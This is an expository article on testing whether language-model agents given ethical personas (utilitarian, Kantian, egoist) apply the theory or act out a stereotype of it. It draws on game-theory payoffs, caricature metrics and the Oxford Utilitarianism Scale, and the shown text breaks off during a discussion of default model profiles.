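# Do language models told to be utilitarian, Kantian or egoist reason from the theory or act out a stereotype of it?

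## Ethical instructions, language model agents and the games they play

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can play simple economic games. A researcher describes the rules, the model replies with a move, and software keeps score. In some experiments, the researcher first tells the model to follow an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism, Kantian ethics or egoism, and later attributes its moves to that theory. This is sound only if the model bases its moves on what the theory requires, but it might instead base them on a popular stereotype of people who hold the theory.

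Suppose a researcher instructs a model "you are a utilitarian" and has it play one round of a game against a stranger, in which each player can cooperate or defect. The model cooperates and explains that cooperation produces the greatest good for the greatest number. In the usual version of the game, a utilitarian calculation does support cooperating. But a model that merely associated the word "utilitarian" with being good to others would have made the same choice and given much the same explanation. The same model with no ethical instruction quite possibly would have too. This round alone is therefore very weak evidence that the model reasoned from utilitarian theory.

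A longer explanation doesn't necessarily apply the ethical theory. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) prints an answer from OpenAI's model GPT-4o, which played a company deciding whether to respect its users' privacy while a rival made the same choice. The model worked through all four outcomes, gave the company's profit in each (44, 22, 66 and 30 units), and chose to violate privacy. Its answer is a careful calculation of self-interest, but it doesn't count the rival's profit or put a value on the users' privacy, and a utilitarian would have to do both.

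### Models, prompts and agents

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes in detail the stages in which a large language model acquires its abilities. During pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's numerical parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of text, over a corpus that may run to trillions of fragments. Fine-tuning continues this on a smaller, more specific collection, such as instructions paired with good answers. Preference tuning then shifts the model towards answers that human raters, or another model standing in for them, rate more highly. Safety training, which is part of these later stages, teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests and avoid harmful output. This matters here because a model strongly trained to avoid harm might behave gently under any ethical label.

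After training, a model's parameters stay fixed, and people steer it through its prompt, the text it receives before it answers. A system prompt is a message that an application's builder places before the conversation to set its terms. A persona prompt tells the model to be, or think like, a certain kind of person. Phelps et al. (2025), for example, gave the older OpenAI model GPT-3.5 roles including a "ruthless equities trader" and a "selfless philanthropist", and *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) uses system prompts to set up benevolent and malicious players. Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, start from the premise that such personas are common but their effect on strategic play is uncertain.

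"You are a Kantian" is a persona prompt too. But while the persona of a ruthless trader doesn't settle exactly what to do in a given game, an ethical theory has content from which a reader can work out what it supports and compare that with the model's move. A researcher can also drop the label and write a principle-only prompt, which states what the theory requires without naming the theory or the philosophers behind it. For both kinds of prompt, the natural baseline is the model's default behaviour, which is what it does in the same situation with no ethical instruction.

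Here, an agent is a language model set to make choices, often over several rounds and with other agents. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agent as a model plus a "harness", the code around the model. In a game, the harness assembles the prompt, extracts the move from the reply and pastes the record of earlier rounds into the next prompt. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the agent needs this record to respond to earlier rounds.

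The ethical label is therefore one line in a longer prompt, and other lines can contradict it. The template in *Psychologically Enhanced AI Agents* (2025) has a slot for a personality description, then the rules of a repeated game, then a note that the player's goal is "not to ensure fairness or cooperation" but to win the highest possible reward for itself. That is reasonable for a study of personality, but if the slot said "you are a utilitarian", the prompt would contain two incompatible instructions, and a model that defected might be obeying the one to maximize its own reward.

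Wording can also have the opposite effect. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) describes the same game in two ways. In the neutral description, the moves are "Cooperate" and "Defect"; in the moralised one, the player must either cooperate fairly or "exploit the other person for personal gain". The payoffs are identical, and in both versions the goal is to maximise one's own points. The moralised wording makes it almost explicit which move is the decent one. Psychologists use the term "demand characteristics" for cues like this, which reveal what behaviour the experimenter expects.

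### The three theories

Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that brings about the most total well-being, with everyone's counting equally, including the agent's own. It is a form of consequentialism, which judges by outcomes. Versions of utilitarianism differ in what they judge by its consequences. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), drawing on Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, lists actions, rules, motives and practices as possibilities. Utilitarians who judge single acts and those who judge general rules may well disagree about whether to tell a particular lie. Utilitarians also disagree about what well-being consists in.

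Kantian ethics starts from the maxim, the principle a person acts on, which includes the act, the circumstances and the purpose. An act is permissible only if the person could will its maxim as a law that everyone follows. Kant also required that we never treat people merely as means to our ends. Readers of Kant disagree about how to apply the first requirement and how it fits with the second. Kant's theory is one of several deontological theories, which hold that duties, rules or rights limit what we may do regardless of the consequences.

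The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) distinguishes descriptive from normative forms of egoism. Psychological egoism, the descriptive form, claims that each person ultimately aims only at their own welfare. Ethical egoism, a normative form, claims that a person morally ought to do an act if, and only if, and because it maximises their self-interest. Rational egoism makes the same claim about what a person ought to do, without restricting the "ought" to morality. An instruction to be an egoist has to mean one of the normative forms, because psychological egoism only describes motives. The instruction also leaves "self-interest" undefined. It might mean satisfying one's desires, having things such as knowledge that are good for a person whether or not they want them, or some mixture. Experiments with games usually equate self-interest with points.

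Short definitions in the research literature sometimes mix a theory with its stereotype. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) gives the usual definition of utilitarianism, as aiming to maximise overall happiness and well-being, but adds that a utilitarian would typically rely on cold reasoning. Utilitarianism doesn't require coldness, because it ranks acts by their results, and an affectionate person who reliably brings about good results does well by that standard. The paper also describes deontology as judging acts by a set of well-established rules. This leaves out Kant's distinctive test, whether a maxim could be a universal law, which many well-established rules might fail.

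### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners, each tempted to betray the other by confessing. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by four payoffs: the temptation T for defecting alone, the reward R for mutual cooperation, the punishment P for mutual defection, and the sucker's payoff S for cooperating alone. They must satisfy T > R > P > S.

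The standard payoffs are T=5, R=3, P=1 and S=0. In each cell below, the first number is your payoff and the second is the other player's.

| Standard game (T=5) | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, you get 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting gets you more points in both cases, so game theorists say that it dominates. The same is true for the other player. If you both reason this way, you get 1 point each, when you could have had 3 each by cooperating.

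A variant raises the temptation to 7 and leaves the rest alone.

| Variant (T=7) | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 7 |
| **You defect** | 7, 0 | 1, 1 |

For a player interested only in their own points, nothing has changed: defection still dominates. The totals have changed, however. In the standard game mutual cooperation yields 6 points between the two players, one-sided defection 5 and mutual defection 2. In the variant, one-sided defection yields 7, so the largest total now lies where exactly one player defects. The general condition for mutual cooperation to give at least as large a total as one-sided defection is

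$$R \ge \tfrac{1}{2}(T+S).$$

The condition holds with T=5, where the right-hand side is 2.5, but fails with T=7, where it is 3.5. Some authors include this condition in the definition of the game and would not count the variant as a prisoner's dilemma.

Those totals of the two players' payoffs make sense only if a point is worth the same to both, and they matter to a utilitarian only if points stand for well-being. The argument that defection dominates requires neither assumption, because it depends only on the order of each player's own payoffs.

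### Playing more than once

So far the game has been one-shot, meaning the players meet only once. If it is repeated, each player can reward or punish what the other did earlier, and the theory then depends heavily on how the game ends.

If both players know the number of rounds in advance, as they do in the ten-round prompts of *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, there is a well-known argument for defecting in every round. In round ten, cooperating can't influence any later round, so self-interested players defect. Both can foresee this, so cooperating in round nine won't secure cooperation in round ten, and they defect there too, and so on back to the first round. The argument requires each player to be certain that the other is rational and reasons in the same way. Even a slight chance that the other will return cooperation can make it sensible to cooperate until near the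 end. In practice, people in long games of fixed length behave much like people who don't know when the game will stop, except in the last few rounds.

The other common design has no announced end, and the game continues after each round with a fixed probability d. At d=0 this is the one-shot game. At d=0.9 it lasts ten rounds on average, the same as the fixed game above, but the backward argument doesn't apply because no round is known to be the last. The closer d is to 1, the more weight a player has to give to how the other will respond.

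Tit-for-tat is the best-known strategy for repeated play. It cooperates in the first round, then copies the other player's previous move. A player who always defects against it gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a total of 9 over five rounds, while steady cooperation would have earned 15. Tit-for-tat won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, the second against 62 rivals whose authors knew the results of the first. Its reputation has since declined somewhat. It finished fourteenth of fifty in a later tournament that closely followed Axelrod's design, and how well any strategy does depends on which others take part.

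### The public goods game

The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Every player starts with some tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all players, whether or not they gave anything. In the notation of *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), player i receives

$$\pi_i = (e - c_i) + \frac{\alpha \sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j}{N},$$

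where e is the starting endowment, c<sub>i</sub> the player's contribution, N the number of players and α the multiplier. The dilemma arises when α lies between 1 and N.

With ten players and a multiplier of 3, one contributed token becomes three, and each player gets 0.3 back. The contributor loses 0.7 of a token, while the group as a whole gains 2. If each player starts with ten tokens, everyone finishes with 30 when all contribute everything and with 10 when nobody contributes. If one player keeps all ten tokens while the other nine contribute everything, that player finishes with 37 and the others with 27 each. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by contributing nothing, whatever the others do, but all of them do worse if nobody contributes than if everyone does.

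### Why researchers assign theories to agents

One motive is to simulate human behaviour. Van Duijn and colleagues note that social scientists have long used artificial agents to test hypotheses when experiments on people would be difficult or costly, and that language models can take on more varied characters than earlier programs could. A second motive is to build agents whose preferences people can state and check. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) uses games of trust, fairness and sequential cooperation to look for social and Kantian preferences in agents' choices. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a survey, describes growing support for systems that combine several ethical frameworks, on the grounds that no single one suits every situation and each can make up for weaknesses in the others.

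*Ethics Training Agents* (2026) describes a system in which students discuss ethical questions with three artificial participants. Each is assigned an ethical theory and a background. The care ethicist is a social welfare student who has done community volunteering, the deontologist studies philosophy, and the pragmatist studies engineering. These backgrounds probably make the discussion livelier, but they also make it harder to tell whether a remark comes from the theory or from an idea of what, say, engineers are like.

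If the agents act out stereotypes, all of these projects go wrong. A simulation that pits "utilitarians" against "Kantians" would compare two popular images of the theories, and a conclusion such as "Kantian groups cooperate more" would only describe what the model associates with the word "Kantian". A system that combines theories so that one corrects another might correct faults that the stereotypes have but the theories do not. Students who argue against a stereotype may believe they have refuted the theory.

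Whether an agent reasons from a theory or acts out a stereotype of it doesn't always matter. A designer who just wants a cooperative agent can use whatever wording produces one, and a researcher who wants to imitate people who call themselves utilitarians may do well with a stereotype if those people fit it. The distinction matters when someone credits the theory for the agent's behavior, because that implies a prediction about games nobody has run yet. Van Duijn and colleagues warn, under the heading of construct validity, that good performance on a test does not establish that the model robustly has the capacity the test was meant to measure. An agent that cooperates at T=5 because "utilitarian" suggests kindness would presumably still cooperate at T=7, where the totals are different, and a researcher who had run only the first game could not tell that it was acting on the stereotype.

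## How a caricature differs from faithful reasoning, a simplified theory and a plain mistake

In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) proposed an experimentally testable definition of caricature for language models that imitate members of social groups. They started from David Perkins's 1975 definition of a caricature as "a symbol that exaggerates measurements relative to individuating norms". On this account, a caricature individuates its subject, by keeping the features that distinguish it from others, and exaggerates those features. A complete distortion is not a caricature, because nobody could recognise the subject in it. A portrayal that merely differs from the average is not one either, since groups really do differ on some topics.

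In one of their examples, OpenAI's GPT-4, writing as a nonbinary person, produced a forum comment on how to read guitar music. The comment contains almost nothing about reading music and instead praises playing as self-expression "that transcends the limits of gender".

### How Cheng and colleagues scored caricature

The method compares three sets of 100 texts. For the target set, the prompt names a persona and a topic, such as a nonbinary person commenting on cars. The default-persona prompt keeps the topic but replaces the persona with "a person". The default-topic prompt keeps the persona but gives no topic.

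The first measurement is individuation, the accuracy with which a classifier can tell target-persona texts from default-persona texts. A program converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The classifier trains on 80% of the texts and predicts which set each remaining text came from. If its accuracy is no better than chance (0.5), the target persona has made no detectable difference and the texts can't be a caricature.

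The second measurement is of exaggeration. The researchers find the words that are significantly more common in the default-topic texts than in the default-persona texts, which are the persona's characteristic words, and the words for which the reverse is true, which are the topic's. They average the embeddings of each group and subtract one average from the other:

$$V = \text{mean}(p_1, \dots, p_k) - \text{mean}(t_1, \dots, t_m)$$

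Here the p's are the embeddings of the k persona words and the t's those of the m topic words. V is a direction that runs from the topic towards the persona. The cosine similarity between a text's embedding and V shows how far the text leans that way. Averaging over each set of texts gives three numbers, and the exaggeration score places the target between the two defaults:

$$E = \frac{a_{\text{target}} - a_{\text{default persona}}}{a_{\text{default topic}} - a_{\text{default persona}}}$$

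If the target texts average 0.30, the default-persona texts 0.10 and the default-topic texts 0.50, the score is (0.30 − 0.10)/(0.50 − 0.10) = 0.5. This means that the target texts' average lies halfway between the averages for what an unspecified person writes about cars and what the persona writes with no topic, not that half of each text is stereotyped.

Cheng and colleagues ran GPT-4 with 15 personas on 30 pairs of general and specific forum topics and on 30 survey questions in an interview format. The classifier could tell every persona from the default more often than chance, and its average accuracy in the interviews was above 0.95 for each persona. On the forum, exaggeration was highest for the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas, and higher for broad topics such as health than for narrow ones. The "woman" persona scored low even though its texts contained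 obvious stereotypes, including an enthusiastic review of a vacuum cleaner, so a low score doesn't show that a simulation is free of stereotypes. GPT-4 is several generations old and these rates are out of date, but the scores are still used. *Shachi* (2025) includes them in a reproduction study with the even older GPT-3.5-turbo.

### Later evidence that personas exaggerate

Later studies compare personas with real people, which gives exaggeration a more direct meaning. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, asked six models where the Republican and Democratic parties stand on political questions, and compared the answers with where the parties' supporters placed themselves. Their formula for a stereotype with a "kernel of truth" can be rearranged as

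$$\text{predicted position} = \text{actual position} + \gamma\,(\text{actual position} - \text{other party's actual position}).$$

A γ of zero means the prediction is accurate, and a positive γ means it exaggerates a real difference. On questions from a long-running American election survey, human respondents had an average γ of 0.44 and GPT-4 had an average of 0.89. If Republican supporters averaged 5 on a seven-point scale and Democratic supporters averaged 3, the human respondents' γ would put the Republican Party at about 5.9 and GPT-4's would put it at about 6.8. All six models had a higher average γ than the human respondents, though the estimates varied widely.

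An agent can match the standard it is compared with on one measure and still be a caricature on another. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, built personas from the answers of real American voters. In their main experiments, with GPT-4o-mini, the gap between how warmly the agents rated their own party and the other party was 15 points wider than among the voters. Deleting the lists of people and groups that each persona "loves" or "hates" reduced the gap to the voters' level, but the agents still attributed every good trait to their own party and every bad one to its opponents.

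The study most closely related to ethical theories is *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* (Shi and Haupt, 2026). It gave seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the professional profiles of 277 real philosophers and asked them to answer a survey as each philosopher would. The models exaggerated a real link between specializing in ancient philosophy and holding an Aristotelian view of practical reason. In the full survey of 1,785 philosophers, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to hold that view. In the models' answers, the difference averaged 68.9 points.

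The evidence conflicts on whether a fuller description of the persona helps. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) reports that more detailed and realistic profiles bring personality scores closer to human norms, while *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) finds that added detail makes personas less distinct from one another and often less accurate. Biographical detail would probably do little to help a model reason from an ethical theory, since a Kantian's age and job don't determine what Kant's theory requires.

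### What changes when the persona is a theory

All these studies judge a persona by how a group of people writes or answers. An agent told to follow a theory should instead be judged by the theory's verdict, which is the choice or set of choices that a declared version of the theory supports in the situation. Even if most people who call themselves utilitarians misjudged a game, what utilitarianism requires in that game would not change.

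A score based on wording can't measure agreement with that standard. Suppose the other player is certain to cooperate in the variant of the prisoner's dilemma with a temptation of 7. Cooperating then yields 6 points in total and defecting yields 7, so a utilitarian who counts both players' points equally should defect. One agent writes "cooperating produces the greatest total, so I cooperate", and another writes "defecting produces the greatest total, so I defect". Only the second agent is right, but their sentences use nearly the same words and would probably get similar exaggeration scores.

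The score would also penalise faithful agents. Cheng and colleagues treat it as a fault when the persona dominates the topic. That is reasonable for a nonbinary person discussing guitar music, but utilitarianism is supposed to bear on almost every choice, so a good utilitarian answer about buying a car might well be mostly about welfare.

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) also provides direct evidence that a persona can change a model's words without changing its behaviour. Prompting 12 models to be agreeable made them describe themselves as much more agreeable, but hardly changed their tendency to give in to a user's opinion, which agreeableness ought to affect.

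The older definition also applies to choices. An agent caricatures a theory if it both individuates and exaggerates. It individuates if its choices differ from its default behaviour in a way people would associate with the theory. It exaggerates if it takes the theory's distinctive behaviour further than the theory supports.

### Three signs of caricature

The easiest sign of a caricature to spot is borrowed vocabulary, where the agent uses the theory's terms but doesn't use them to reach a decision. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) reports trolley-problem answers like this from a small Meta model. In one, the model says diverting the trolley is justifiable "from a utilitarian perspective" but never commits to a choice. Vocabulary is weak evidence, though, because faithful agents use it too and the prompt may require it. For example, a prompt in *Where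 Paths Split* (2026) requires the model to begin its reason with the words "From a", followed by the name of an ethical framework and "perspective".

The second sign is exaggerated signature behaviour. A signature behaviour is an act popularly associated with a theory, such as sacrificing one person to save five in the case of utilitarianism. It is a sign of caricature only when the agent does it where the theory doesn't support it, for example by sacrificing someone when a harmless option would save the same five.

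The third sign is that the agent misses an implication of the theory that the theory's popular image leaves out or contradicts. For example, utilitarianism requires defecting when the temptation payoff is 7. An agent that cooperates there because utilitarians are supposed to be generous shows both the second and third signs. But an agent may also miss the implication and do what it would have done without the theory. In that case the third sign occurs alone and is not evidence of caricature.

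### Simple versions, errors and defaults

A short statement of a theory can be faithful. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) states Bentham's act utilitarianism, which applies the test of greatest total well-being to single acts, in one sentence. That is enough to settle the game above. A simplification causes trouble when it changes verdicts. *Incoherent by Design?* gives two short accounts of when a utilitarian would lie. In one, the lie must prevent harm and increase overall happiness. In the other, a lie is justified if the truth would harm oneself or others. Suppose a mechanic will lose a customer by reporting that the brakes are faulty. The second account permits a lie because the truth harms the mechanic, but utilitarianism forbids it because the driver may die.

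If the prompt contains the second account, though, an agent that lies about the brakes is following its instructions. It is fair to compare the agent's reasoning with the version of the theory in the prompt, and the researcher is responsible for any mismatch between that version and utilitarianism. An agent that follows a simplified theory will also accept its odd implications, whereas an agent acting on a stereotype will tend to stop when the implications no longer look typical of the theory.

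An agent makes a reasoning error if, for example, it sets out to maximise the total but adds up the payoffs wrongly or misreads a row of the table. Such errors should also appear when the same model does the same sums with no ethical label, and there is no reason for them to favour the stereotype. Consistency checks catch only some of these problems. *Incoherent by Design?* tests whether a model applies one ethical stance coherently across different wordings of the same conflict, so an agent that caricatured the stance in the same way every time would pass.

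An agent may also ignore its label. In *Imperfectly Imperfect*, Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026) gave agents personas with different levels of reflectiveness, then tested them on questions that tempt people into a particular wrong answer. One is how much dirt is in a hole three feet deep, wide and long. Many people multiply and say 27 cubic feet, although a hole contains no dirt. In four runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, every agent got full marks on both of the study's tests of this kind, including those given unreflective personas.

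A model's default behaviour can easily be mistaken for ethical reasoning. The two models in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* often avoided direct personal harm when given no theory to follow, and in everyday dilemmas they chose the deontological option. If such a model were told "you are a Kantian", its refusal to harm anyone would make the prompt seem to have worked. Testing a second model may not help much, because models have similar defaults. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from eight developers made broadly similar judgments, which emphasised fairness and minimising harm.

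### Comparing three verdicts

These explanations predict different choices, so a researcher can tell them apart by writing down the theory's verdict, the choice the stereotype suggests and the model's default choice for each situation. Weatherhead and colleagues similarly sort answers into correct ones, the tempting error and other errors. A wrong answer is much more informative if someone predicted it in advance.

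When a situation offers only two options, at least two of the three explanations must predict the same choice, so no single situation of this kind can separate all three. One remedy is to add a third option. Suppose an agent divides aid between two towns of equal size, with well-being measured in points.

| Plan | Town A | Town B | Total | Who would choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 6 | 6 | 12 | the model by default |
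| Unequal shares | 3 | 11 | 14 | a utilitarian |
| Abandon town A | 0 | 13 | 13 | a stereotype of the ruthless utilitarian |

The agent has no stake in the outcome, so self-interest can't explain its choice. The third plan looks typically utilitarian because one group suffers for another's benefit, but it produces less well-being than the second.

The other remedy is to keep two options and combine sets of situations. In the table below, X is always the theory's verdict and Y is the alternative.

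| Set | Theory | Stereotype | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Y |
| 2 | X | Y | X |
| 3 | X | X | Y |

An agent that follows the theory chooses X in all three sets. One that follows the stereotype chooses Y, Y, X, and one that ignores its label chooses Y, X, Y. Any two of the sets are enough to tell these patterns apart. X should be cooperation in some situations and defection in others, so that an agent can't get a perfect score by always cooperating. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* takes a similar precaution by making disagreement the answer that fits the persona for about half of the 360 statements it uses to test ethical personas.

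The researcher has to measure the default by running the same model many times without the ethical instruction. The researcher also has to write down the stereotype's choice before the experiment starts, perhaps based on a survey of people who have never studied ethics. This is necessary because utilitarians are known both as ruthless and as selflessly generous, and someone who picks between the two after seeing the results can make almost any mistake look like a caricature.

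### An invented result

Suppose an agent faces 40 situations, each with three options. In 20 familiar situations, the theory and the stereotype favour the same option, and the default is a different one. In the other 20, which are unfamiliar, the theory's choice, the stereotype's choice and the default are all different. The agent makes the theory's choice in 19 of the familiar situations but in only 7 of the unfamiliar ones. In the remaining 13 unfamiliar situations, it makes the stereotype's choice 11 times and the default choice twice.

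The 19 correct choices show that the label had an effect, since an agent behaving as usual would have missed those cases. They don't show that the agent applied the theory, because the stereotype would have produced the same 19. In the unfamiliar set, choosing at random would give about 6.7 correct answers, so 7 is no evidence of applying the theory either. The misses are more telling. If the agent were equally likely to land on either wrong option, the chance of 11 or more out of 13 matching the stereotype would be

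$$\frac{\binom{13}{11}+\binom{13}{12}+\binom{13}{13}}{2^{13}} = \frac{78+13+1}{8192} \approx 0.011,$$

or about 1 in 90. This assumes that the situations are independent. If they were really four games, each reworded five times, the 11 matching misses might amount to only three or four separate pieces of evidence.

The model may also get unfamiliar cases wrong because the sums are harder, and a careless calculation may happen to produce the stereotype's option. The researcher can test this by removing the label and asking the same model which option has the largest total. If it now gets 19 of 20 right, it can do the arithmetic, and caricature becomes the better explanation. If it gets 7 right and makes the same mistakes, the experiment has mainly shown that the model is weak at arithmetic. The researcher can also check whether a simple rule in the prompt accounts for all 11 misses, in which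 case the model may have been following that rule.

### When philosophers dispute the verdict

These distinctions all rely on an answer key, but philosophers disagree about what the theories imply, so an agent's "mistake" might be a respectable minority reading. Language models tend to understate this disagreement. In Shi and Haupt's study, philosophers' answers to a question varied 1.4 to 2.4 times as much as the models' imitations of them. A researcher who asks a model to write the answer key may therefore never notice a dispute.

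Researchers can avoid much of the problem by naming a version of the theory. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, draws on 53 experts in moral philosophy. For 150 of its scenarios, they wrote scoring criteria strictly within one named theory, such as Kantian deontology or Benthamite act utilitarianism, and a second expert reviewed each set. The 2025 models it tested averaged 65.9 out of 100 on Kantian reasoning and 64.8 on utilitarian reasoning, against 58.0 for Aristotelian virtue ethics and 56.7 for Gauthier's contractarianism, a theory that grounds morality in bargains between self-interested people. The lower scores on less familiar theories hint that models may also miss the less familiar implications of a well-known theory, but they don't establish it. The criteria also grade the reasoning without specifying a correct choice, so an experiment on choices would still need its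 own answer key. When experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions to the general scenarios, both sides scored about the same.

If competent readers of the declared version of a theory disagree about a case, the answer key can list every choice they defend, and the agent is wrong only if it picks something else. Disputed cases are best scored separately. Gürdal and Torul (2026), in *Silicon Experts*, compared 15 models with a panel of leading economists on 885 propositions and found that the models did systematically worse where the economists were split. If most of the disputed cases in an ethics test were in its unfamiliar half, a similar drop there could be mistaken for caricature.

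Setting aside disputed implications makes the test less demanding, because the unfamiliar implications are often the disputed ones. This matters little for utilitarian agents in simple games, where the payoffs and a declared way of adding them up usually determine the answer. It matters more for Kantian agents, because their verdicts depend on how one describes the maxim, and two careful readers can describe the same move differently.

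## Utilitarian agents: harming some to help others, and caring about everyone equally

Utilitarians have a reputation for both ruthlessness and selfless generosity, and their theory gives some support to each. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, trace these reputations to two ways in which utilitarianism departs from ordinary morality. Instrumental harm is willingness to harm some people as a means to a greater good. Impartial beneficence is giving everyone's welfare equal weight, even when this leaves oneself and those close to one worse off. They illustrate the two with an incident from 2017, when disability activists stopped the philosopher Peter Singer from speaking to a Canadian student club. Singer defends infanticide in some cases of severe disability, but his arguments also inspired effective altruism, the movement the club promoted, which aims to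 help others as effectively as possible.

Impartial beneficence is more basic than the willingness to harm some people to help others. If everyone's welfare counts equally and nothing else counts, then harming one person is right whenever it does more good than any alternative. But a willingness to harm doesn't imply impartial beneficence, since an egoist may be willing to harm people while caring nothing for the greater good.

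### The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale

Kahane and colleagues built a questionnaire, the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, to measure the two attitudes separately. People rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Impartial beneficence (5 items) | Instrumental harm (4 items) |
|---|---|
| One must sacrifice a leg if only that will save a life | Harming an innocent person is right if it is a necessary means to helping several others |
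| We should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs one | Torturing an innocent person is permissible if it is necessary to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds |
| People should care equally about all human beings | Innocent people must sometimes die as collateral damage if more are saved |
| Failing to help is as wrong as actively harming | Brief political oppression is right if nothing else will secure people's happiness |
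| Keeping money one doesn't need is wrong if effective charities could use it | |

In a sample of 282 people, the average score was 3.65 for beneficence and 3.31 for harm, and the two scores were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.14). Among 81 academics and graduate students in moral philosophy, the correlation was 0.75. The researchers had recruited from both utilitarian and anti-utilitarian institutes, which probably raised that figure. Still, the difference suggests that the two attitudes are more closely linked in people who have thought the theory through. A model that had learned only the theory's popular image might well express one attitude without the other.

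### Why trolley problems measure only one dimension

In the standard trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a person in front of it. Neither case asks the decider to give anything up, or to choose between a friend and a stranger. Kahane and colleagues cite several studies in which people who approved of such sacrifices tended to have more psychopathic traits, which would be surprising if the answers measured concern for everyone's welfare. But in their own sample, people with higher beneficence scores also judged the sacrifices somewhat less wrong (a correlation of 0.21, against 0.32 for harm scores), so the two dimensions are not completely separate here.

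Diverting the trolley isn't distinctively utilitarian. In an online game, 73% of some 15 million votes on the original trolley problem were for pulling the lever. In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models 27 trolley problems from that game, with a prompt that described each model as an ethics expert guided by a named philosophy. Naming utilitarianism raised the average rate of pulling the lever from 66% to 82%. They read a high rate as a possible sign of utilitarian leanings, but in one of the problems pulling the lever means sacrificing strangers to save a best friend, which utilitarianism gives no reason to do. The increase might partly reflect a greater readiness to intervene.

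Wording can matter even more than the label. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, asked GPT-4o "Should I pull the lever?" without describing the case, and got a yes 14% of the time. Describing the case raised the figure to 100%, and asking whether pulling the lever was morally permissible raised it to 99%. Most of the difference came from refusals and evasive answers to the first wording, which someone who used only that wording might have mistaken for a rejection of utilitarianism. In the footbridge case, the figure was 0% in every version.

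### Objections to the scale

The Oxford scale covers more of utilitarianism than trolley problems do, but unevenly. *The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale* classifies three of the five beneficence items as duties to help, one as about failures to act, and only one as about impartiality. An agent that gave generously but always put its friends first could therefore get a high beneficence score.

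A strict act utilitarian needn't agree with every item either. The first harm item doesn't say how bad the harm is or how much it helps, and killing someone to cure several headaches would fail any utilitarian calculation. A utilitarian might also disagree with an item about caring equally for everyone, because they believe that children do better when parents favour their own. The theory supports high scores on both subscales, but not necessarily a 7 on every item. Kahane and colleagues deliberately put classical act utilitarianism at the top of the scale, so the scale would underrate an agent that faithfully followed a rule-based version.

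Instructions about how to think can also shift only one subscale. Capraro, Everett and Earp (2019), in *Priming intuition disfavors instrumental harm but not impartial beneficence*, told some participants to rely on reason and others on emotion. The average harm score was 4.27 in the reason group and 3.54 in the emotion group, while beneficence hardly differed (4.02 and 4.14). If models respond as people do, a prompt that describes utilitarians as coldly rational might raise harm scores because of the word "rational", regardless of what the model has learned about utilitarianism.

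The scale measures agreement with statements, and a model can agree with a statement without acting on it. The items are also public, so they probably appear in models' training data, along with discussions of how utilitarians answer them.

### What a stereotype would score

Suppose an agent told to be a utilitarian averages 6.5 on harm and 4 on beneficence. It has adopted the ruthless half of the theory's reputation and left out the half that demands sacrifices from the agent itself. Its overall average hides this:

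$$\frac{5 \times 4 + 4 \times 6.5}{9} \approx 5.1$$

Only 4% of Kahane and colleagues' 282 participants averaged 5 or more, so this agent's overall score would make it look strongly utilitarian. Its subscale scores distinguish it from other possible agents. All the numbers here are invented.

| Agent | Beneficence | Harm | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ethical instruction | 4 | 2 | 3.1 |
| Ruthless stereotype | 4 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
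| Selfless stereotype | 6.5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Strict act utilitarian | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

### The default profile

Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025), in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, gave the scale to 15 models from 2023 and 2024 with no ethical instruction. Models' answers depend on how a prompt lists the options, so the researchers averaged the results over six versions of the instructions, some with the rating scale reversed. Each model rated every statement ten times per version, reasoning before each rating, and gave 540 answers in total. Five of the 30 subscale averages were too unstable to use.

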